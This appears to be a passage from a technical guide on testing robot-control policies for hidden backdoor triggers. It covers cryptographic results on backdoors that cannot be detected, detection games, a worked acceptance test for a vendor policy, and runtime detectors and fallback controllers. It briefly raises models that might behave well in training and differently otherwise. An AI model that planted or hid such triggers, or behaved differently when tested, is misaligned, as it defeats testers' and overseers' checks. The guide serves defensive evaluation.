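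A search guided by falling returns relies on partial responses in much the same way. Suppose π is 5 percent, and the tester thinks a trigger, if there is one, is equally likely to be gradual or all-or-nothing. The search finds 90 percent of gradual triggers and almost none of the all-or-nothing ones. After an unsuccessful search, the probability of a trigger is 2.8 percent. A tester who assumed every trigger was gradual would calculate 0.5 percent.

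If the policy does have a trigger, the chance that it is all-or-nothing rises from 50 to 91 percent after the search finds nothing. More searches of the same kind can therefore achieve very little, and even an unlimited number would leave the probability of a trigger at about 2.6 percent. The tester has to switch to a method that does not depend on the same assumption, as the searchers did in 2011 when they used sonar instead of listening for beacons.

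### Backdoors that no practical search can find

Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors cannot be found by any practical search. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies classifiers that assign each input to one of two classes. The attacker trains the classifier and keeps a secret key, which lets them change almost any input slightly so that the classifier gives the wrong answer.

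Their most general theorem concerns a tester with black-box access, who can submit inputs and see the answers but cannot look inside the classifier. It assumes, as most cryptography does, that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Under this assumption, an attacker can add a backdoor to a classifier produced by any training method so that no efficient tester can find even one input on which the altered and original classifiers differ. A tester is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Trying every input would eventually find a difference, but the time needed grows exponentially.

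For such a backdoor, d is practically zero for every search a tester could feasibly run, however clever. Recordings of earlier attacks would not help, because even someone who has seen many triggered inputs cannot create a new one without the key. A tester who can read the network might notice tampering, but still could not find an input that sets off the backdoor.

Another of their theorems covers white-box access, where the tester sees all the weights and the training data. Even then, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. This result needs more specific assumptions, such as the difficulty of certain lattice problems, which also underlie encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. It applies only to networks with one hidden layer, where the first set of weights is random and never trained.

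Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended white-box undetectability to deep networks in July 2026. In their result, even a tester with unlimited computing power can barely distinguish the two kinds of network. If the first layer compresses a million input numbers to 100, the chance of passing any test differs by about 1 percentage point, ignoring logarithmic factors. The theorem has three conditions:

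- The first layer consists of random weights that training never changes.
- In the remaining layers, small changes in the input cannot cause very large changes in the output, or the reverse.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range.

Unlike the 2022 backdoor, this one lets its owner take any input and produce a very different one to which the network gives nearly the same output. A security camera with such a backdoor might treat an intruder like an empty corridor. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the secret can find such a pair of inputs efficiently. But every network that meets the conditions contains such pairs, even if nobody has tampered with it, so finding one would not prove tampering.

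Bogdanov and colleagues also report a weakness in the earlier white-box work, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn had pointed out to them. In the version based on lattice problems, someone without the key can efficiently find misleading inputs at least as strong as the attacker's, so the backdoor, though undetectable, gives its owner no special power.

Nobody has proved white-box undetectability for networks trained in the ordinary way, which changes every layer. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a backdoor that weight-based defenses failed to stop in experiments, and gives a proof for an idealized case. A full proof would probably require a mathematical description of the distribution of trained networks' weights, which does not yet exist.

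### Recognizing a trigger when it appears

A defender who cannot tell whether a model is backdoored may still be able to recognize the trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function from a known class. The function answers 0 or 1 for each input.
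2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function from the same class. It must give a different answer on the trigger, but may differ from the original on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender has white-box access and can draw random inputs. The trigger must be chosen at random, because an attacker who could choose it could hide the backdoor too easily.

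A defender with unlimited computing power almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible combination of answers.

The defender wins by learning a new function from a limited number of the suspect function's answers, usually none of them altered. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes a majority vote on the input in question, and raises an alarm if the vote disagrees with the suspect function. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and an ε of 1 in 10 million, the constants in the proof give at most 0.1 percent false alarms and about 0.2 percent missed triggers.

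This method works better as triggers get rarer, the opposite of random testing. But large networks are very flexible, and for a VC dimension of one million, the same proof guarantees at most 5 percent missed triggers only if ε is below 1 in 400 million.

The general method also takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defense exists for any class of functions that a program can learn efficiently from examples. An even faster defense exists for decision trees of moderate size when all inputs are equally likely. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and the defender only has to check whether the input led to an unusually long series.

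No efficient defender can detect triggered behavior noticeably better than a coin toss across the class of all logical circuits of moderate size, which includes almost any practical computation. This result assumes that one-way functions exist and that a program can be scrambled so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from.

Another response to the 2022 theorems is to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, query the model on random inputs related to the suspicious one, where the model is usually correct, and combine the answers. Their proofs require the correct answers to follow a simple pattern, such as a linear function or a polynomial. That would be hard to establish for the best torques of a hopping robot.

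### From classifiers to policies

Part of the black-box result seems to extend to policies that act over time, although none of these theorems covers them. At each step, a policy without memory maps an observation to an action, much as a classifier maps an input to a class. Running an episode amounts to submitting a series of observations. If no efficient tester can find an observation on which the altered policy acts differently, no feasible number of simulated episodes will reveal one either, provided the simulator is also efficient. This is an inference, and a full proof would have to handle continuous actions and policies with memory.

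Such a backdoor may be hard to use on a physical robot because the attacker has to deliver a precise input. This is easy with access to the software that passes on the sensor readings but much harder through a noisy camera.

The white-box theorems carry over less well, because policies rarely have a first layer that training leaves unchanged. Christiano and colleagues' guarantees do not transfer directly either, because they depend on inputs being drawn independently from a fixed distribution. A policy's actions affect what it observes next, and one altered action can lead it into states that the original policy would never reach. Errors also accumulate over an episode. A false alarm rate of 0.1 percent per input produces an average of one false alarm in every episode of 1,000 steps. If the trigger is a sequence, the relevant input is the whole history, so the class of possible functions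 is much larger.

The fact that a policy acts over time can also help the tester. A classifier gives one answer per input, but a policy that has begun to respond to a trigger may wobble, slow down or lose reward over many steps, and Chen and colleagues' search uses these signs. The theorems show that an attacker can build a backdoor that no efficient search will find, but they don't show that every backdoor is like that, so the search's success doesn't contradict them.

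We can conclude little about accidental triggers from the theorems. Christiano and colleagues were interested in systems that might learn, without any attacker, to cooperate when they see signs that they are in training and to behave differently otherwise. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the kind of scrambling in their impossibility proof, although trained networks can be hard to understand for other reasons. They also suggest that a developer who has the training data and a record of the whole training process may be able to detect a trigger that is invisible in the finished model.

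## Making the acceptance decision and limiting the remaining risk

Each kind of test result supports only a narrow claim, and people often leave out the conditions when they repeat that claim. The table pairs common overclaims with wording the results support. The search result comes from the worked case below, and the other figures come from earlier examples.

| Result | Overclaim | Supported claim |
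|---|---|---|
| 100 episodes with an average return of 3,544 | "The policy scores about 3,500." | "In the default Hopper simulator, the mean return is at least 3,054, at 95 percent confidence, if returns lie between 0 and 4,000." |
| 10,000 random episodes without a failure | "The policy fails in fewer than 3 of 10,000 episodes." | "Under the attached test distribution and failure rule, the failure probability is at most 0.03 percent, at 95 percent confidence." |
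| A weighted estimate of 0.16 percent, with hard shoves in half of 1,000 episodes | "The failure rate is 0.16 percent, give or take 0.01." | "The estimated failure rate under the attached test distribution is 0.16 percent, assuming that hard shoves and about 500 other episodes covered every important kind of failure." |
| A search that found nothing | "The policy has no backdoor." | "A search of up to 1,000 episodes found no trigger. The same search found 24 of 30 triggers that the tester planted in copies of the policy." |

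The tester should state the test distribution and the failure rule in the report, and should not give a single total for all episodes. Only episodes drawn at random from the test distribution count toward the bound on the failure rate, so readers who see "tested in 100,000 episodes" could wrongly infer a bound of 3 in 100,000 if the total includes other episodes.

### A Hopper policy from an outside vendor

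Suppose a buyer receives a Hopper policy and its weights from a vendor, but not the training data. The buyer can run 100,000 simulated episodes and will tolerate a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. An episode fails if the robot falls or the return is below 3,000. The test distribution imitates the intended site, with varying floor friction, sensor noise, light bumps, and a hard shove in 1 episode in 500. Before testing, the buyer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that somebody planted a trigger.

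| Part of the test | Episodes | Rule set in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Random episodes | 50,000 | Reject the policy at the second failure |
| Weighted sampling | 10,000, half with a hard shove | Use the result to limit where the robot may work |
| Search | 40,000 | Reject if a confirmed trigger defeats this policy but not trusted ones |

Random episodes get the largest share of the budget because they have to show that the failure rate is below the limit of 1 in 10,000. About 30,000 episodes without a failure would be enough, but the buyer would then have a 26 percent chance of rejecting a good policy that fails only once in 100,000 episodes. With 50,000 episodes and one failure allowed, that chance drops to 9 percent. Spending the whole budget on random episodes would only lower the upper bound on the failure rate from 6 to 3 in 100,000 if no failures occurred.

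The 50,000 random episodes contain only about 100 hard shoves, too few to show how well the policy handles them, so the weighted test adds 5,000 more.

Most of the search budget goes to measuring the detection rate d, because a failed search is hard to interpret without it. The buyer uses up to 1,000 episodes to search the delivered policy and up to 30,000 to search 30 copies with planted triggers. The other 9,000 are for replays and false-alarm checks. Searching the copies may take much less than the maximum, since Chen and colleagues report that their tree search found a trigger in an average of 46 simulator steps on Humanoid and 384 on Ant. The buyer should fix the search settings and then search the delivered policy first, because a confirmed trigger would make the other tests unnecessary.

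Suppose the search finds nothing in the delivered policy and finds 24 of the 30 planted triggers. The estimated d is 80 percent, and the buyer can be 95 percent confident that it is above 64 percent. The probability that the policy has a trigger like the planted ones falls from 5 percent to about 1 percent, or to 1.8 percent if d is only 64 percent.

None of the random episodes fails, so the failure probability is at most 6 in 100,000. In the weighted test, the robot falls after 10 of the 5,000 hard shoves. Each fall has a weight of 0.004, so hard shoves cause an estimated 4 failures per million episodes under the test distribution. The upper bound on h, the failure rate after a hard shove, is 0.34 percent.

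With that bound, the buyer can approve a rougher site than the one in the test. If 1 episode in 100 includes a hard shove, the shoves cause at most 3.4 failures per 100,000 episodes. Adding the 6 from the random test gives 9.4, just under the tolerated 10. If 1 episode in 50 included a hard shove, the total would be 12.8 and the buyer could not approve the site. Each of the two bounds has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, so the combined claim has 90 percent confidence. The acceptance statement could read:

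> The buyer accepts version 1.3 of the policy for flat floors where at most 1 episode in 100 includes a hard shove. Under these conditions, with everything else following the attached test distribution, the policy fails in at most 1 episode in 10,000, at 90 percent confidence. Failure means a fall or a return below 3,000. The evidence is 50,000 random episodes without a failure and 5,000 hard shoves with 10 falls, all in simulation. A search of up to 1,000 episodes found no trigger, and the same search found 24 of 30 triggers that the buyer planted in copies of the policy. This acceptance does not cover deliberate attacks, other conditions or other versions.

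If one random episode had failed, the bound would have been 9.5 in 100,000. The policy would still have passed, but only for sites where hard shoves are no more common than in the test.

### When the circumstances are different

**The buyer trusts the data source.** If the buyer's own staff recorded the data and trained the policy, the starting probability of a planted trigger might be 0.1 percent. The same search would lower it to 0.02 percent, a drop that is unlikely to affect the decision. Accidental triggers are still possible, so the buyer can move most of the search budget to weighted tests and to searches that favor likely disturbances. The random test stays the same because its bound does not depend on who trained the policy. If the buyer trusts only some of the contributors, *COPA*, by Wu, Li and colleagues, describes a way to certify offline learning against an attacker who controls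 a subset of the training trajectories. Only a buyer who does the training can use this method.

If no simulator exists, a buyer might manage 300 trials on a physical robot. If none fails, the buyer can rule out only failure probabilities above 1 percent, which is a hundred times the tolerated rate. The buyer can still feed recorded observations to the policy and check its actions against a trusted policy or a written rule. A tree search is impractical because nobody can return a real robot to exactly the same state hundreds of times.

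The buyer should then refuse unsupervised use, but could allow a trial at low speed with an operator who can stop the robot. Trial episodes count toward the random test if every intervention counts as a failure and the conditions match the intended use. At 200 episodes a day, reaching 30,000 would take 150 days. The trial's advantage over simulation is that it includes the real floor, motors and sensors.

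**If an adversary controls the deployment environment**, the exposure rate q in testing does not predict q in use, because the adversary can present the trigger in every episode. The bound of 6 in 100,000 no longer applies, so the risk depends on whether the policy has a trigger and how often the trigger works. In the worked case, the probability of a trigger is about 1 percent after the search. If the trigger works 80 percent of the time, an attacked episode fails with a probability of about 0.8 percent, which is about 80 times the tolerated rate.

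To reach 1 in 10,000 by searching alone, the buyer would need a detection rate of about 99.8 percent. Demonstrating that rate would take roughly 1,260 planted triggers with no misses, and up to 1.26 million episodes. Even then, the result would cover only triggers like the planted ones. Unless the buyer can keep attackers away from the sensors and the robot's surroundings, it should reject the policy for this use.

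### Operating limits and a fallback controller

Some precautions work even when the trigger is unknown. A limit on speed or motor torque, enforced outside the policy, reduces the harm from every bad action. A fence keeps people from pushing the robot, and a check for frozen or physically inconsistent readings can block some sensor triggers. These precautions also make the acceptance claim more credible, because they keep operating conditions close to test conditions.

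A runtime detector monitors the policy as it runs and raises an alarm when the policy's behavior looks wrong. A fallback controller then takes over and brings the system to a safe state. This controller should be simple and share no training data with the policy. A wheeled robot can often just brake, but a hopping robot that freezes in mid-air will fall, so its fallback must be able to balance and land.

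There may be little time to intervene before a backdoored policy fails. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) reports that such policies typically needed at least 7 consecutive bad actions to fail in Atari games and at least 10 in contests between simulated robots. In Hopper, ten steps take 0.08 seconds, and some policies may fail even sooner because one bad action can topple the robot.

### Detecting unfamiliar behavior

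PolicyGuard needs only the observations and actions, not the policy's weights. Guo and Huang first recorded 20,000 episodes in a clean environment. They then fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, to predict the final reward from the states and actions. Its uncertainty is higher for combinations unlike those in the recordings.

The model requires a complete episode as input, but the episode is still unfinished while the policy is running. The program therefore joins the steps so far to the endings of recorded clean episodes, computes the uncertainty of the current step in each combination, and averages the middle half of the values. It raises an alarm if the average is high.

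Given one triggered step and one normal step, the method rated the triggered step as more suspicious about 86 percent of the time, whether the trigger was an image patch or an opponent's moves. It did slightly better when the researchers added the backdoor as an explicit rule, like the one in policy B, while several competing methods did no better than chance. Guo and Huang also prove that triggered steps have higher expected uncertainty, but the proof assumes that these steps look less like clean behavior to the model, and a tester would mostly want to know whether that is true.

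Against Rathbun and colleagues' attack with natural-looking rewards, PolicyGuard detected 75 percent of triggered steps in Pong and 80 percent in Breakout. It also flagged about 10 percent of normal steps, which would mean about 100 false alarms in a 1,000-step episode. If alarms were independent, requiring them on three of four consecutive steps would reduce false alarms to about four per episode and still detect about 74 percent of triggers in Pong within the first four steps. Real alarms probably cluster, so the buyer would have to measure the rule's detection and false-alarm rates.

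Four unnecessary takeovers per episode could easily do more harm than the trigger. If the fallback fails once in 1,000 takeovers, those four cause a failure in about 0.4 percent of episodes, which is 40 times the tolerated rate. The buyer should therefore run the random test with the detector and fallback switched on, and accept or reject the whole system.

In the adversarial case above, a detector that catches 74 percent of triggers and a fallback that succeeds 90 percent of the time would reduce the probability that an attacked episode fails from 0.8 to about 0.3 percent, which is still far too high.

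PolicyGuard held up against attackers who knew about it. In two robot contests, Guo and Huang chose bad actions that looked normal to the model. The backdoor did not work until they had altered more than 40 percent of the training data, and by then the policy's normal performance had dropped and its triggered behavior was easy to detect again. All the experiments were in simulation, and detection became much worse when the researchers added large random errors to the observations.

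### Correcting actions as the policy runs

Yu and colleagues' BehaviorGuard detects unusual behavior and also corrects it. It records how often the policy favors each action in clean runs, then gives every new step a drift score:

drift = ½ × Σ ((probability of action − its clean average) ÷ its clean standard deviation)².

The sum covers all available actions. When five steps in a row score above the 95th percentile of clean steps, the program starts replacing the policy's action, with a probability of one half at each step. The replacement is the most common action at the same point in the clean runs.

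In three contests between simulated robots, a version of BehaviorGuard adapted to opponents detected 88 to 92 percent of triggered episodes and raised a false alarm in 1 percent of clean ones. In the Atari game Breakout, the trigger cut the average score from 445 to 33, and BehaviorGuard raised it to 518. With BehaviorGuard on but no trigger, the score was only 465, so the replacement actions may just be good moves in this game.

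BehaviorGuard's replacement actions would be less suitable for Hopper because it chooses them by the time since the episode began, not by the robot's current state. It could apply the torques for a landing while the robot is taking off. Yu and colleagues leave continuous actions and attackers who deliberately keep the drift small for future work. An operator also has to record new clean runs whenever the policy or its usual opponents change.

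Chen and colleagues' Plan2Cleanse stores the triggers that its search found before deployment and replaces the policy's action when an opponent's move comes close to one of them. To choose the replacement, it simulates several hundred short continuations from the current state, using slightly altered versions of the policy's own actions, and picks the action with the best predicted return. On Humanoid, the trigger reduced the policy's win rate to 34.7 percent, and replanning raised it to 53.3 percent, above the 47.0 percent of a clean policy. On Ant, replanning reached only 31.3 percent, while retraining the policy with PolicyCleanse reached 40.3 percent.

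Replanning starts only when a move resembles a known trigger, so it does not affect normal play. It also cannot protect the buyer in the worked case, whose search found no triggers. It is more useful to an operator who discovers a trigger in a policy already in use and cannot replace the policy immediately. The operator also needs a fast simulator of the current situation, because each decision on Humanoid or Ant took about 2,000 simulated steps, and a Hopper has to choose a new action every 8 milliseconds.

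### Removing unused directions from the observation

*Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter applied to the observation before the policy receives it. The method records observations in a clean environment and finds the directions in which they vary, where a direction can be a single reading or a fixed combination of several. The filter keeps the directions with substantial variation and removes everything else, including any trigger that lies entirely in the removed directions.

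The method has a guarantee. With high probability, the filtered policy's expected discounted return under attack falls short of the best possible by at most

L × σ ÷ (1 − γ)² + ε.

Here σ measures how much clean observations vary in the removed directions, and L limits how sharply the policy's action probabilities can change with the observation. γ is the discount factor, and ε shrinks as the defender records more clean observations. The bound can be weak. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, L = 1 and σ = 0.001, the first term is 10, compared with a highest possible return of 100.

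In a boxing game where the observation is 32 numbers from the game's memory, the attacker hid the trigger in a number that is always zero in normal play. The filter removed the trigger and restored the policy's normal performance. With about 30,000 recorded clean observations, it did the same for a trigger patch in a corner of the Breakout screen. In both games, performance fell when Bharti and colleagues kept too few or too many directions.

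Later tests differ on how much the filter lowers scores in normal play. Chen and colleagues found that the clean Breakout score fell from 22.9 to 21.5 in shortened games. Yu and colleagues found a drop from 445 to 212 in their version, which would be unacceptable. Different choices of which directions to keep may explain part of the gap.

The filter would probably not stop Gong and colleagues' Hopper trigger, because it has to keep the three velocities, which vary constantly as the robot hops. The method works best against patterns that never occur in normal operation, which are also the ones random testing cannot find. It raises no alarms, so an operator who relies on it alone will not learn of an attack.

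### Retesting after an update

An acceptance statement covers only the version tested, because every bound in it describes one fixed policy. Retraining on a small amount of new data can change weights throughout the network, which can change the policy's action in any state. *UBA-ORL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a trigger response that was weak at audit can grow after a later update.

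The tested version includes the software that prepares observations and passes on actions, as well as any detector and fallback. The buyer can record a cryptographic hash of these files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. If the vendor runs the policy as a remote service, the buyer can't do this, but can send the same recorded observations every day and compare the responses. This will expose a general update but not a change that affects only triggered observations.

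The buyer can reuse the random test if the policy and the software around it choose actions without randomness, and the new version chooses the same action at every step of the 50,000 recorded episodes. All those episodes would then have gone the same way, so the bound of 6 in 100,000 still applies, provided that the vendor had not seen the recordings. The buyer still has to repeat the search, because the new version may act differently in states that the random episodes never reached. Replaying old failures is a quick first check but, as with KataGo, it cannot replace a new search.
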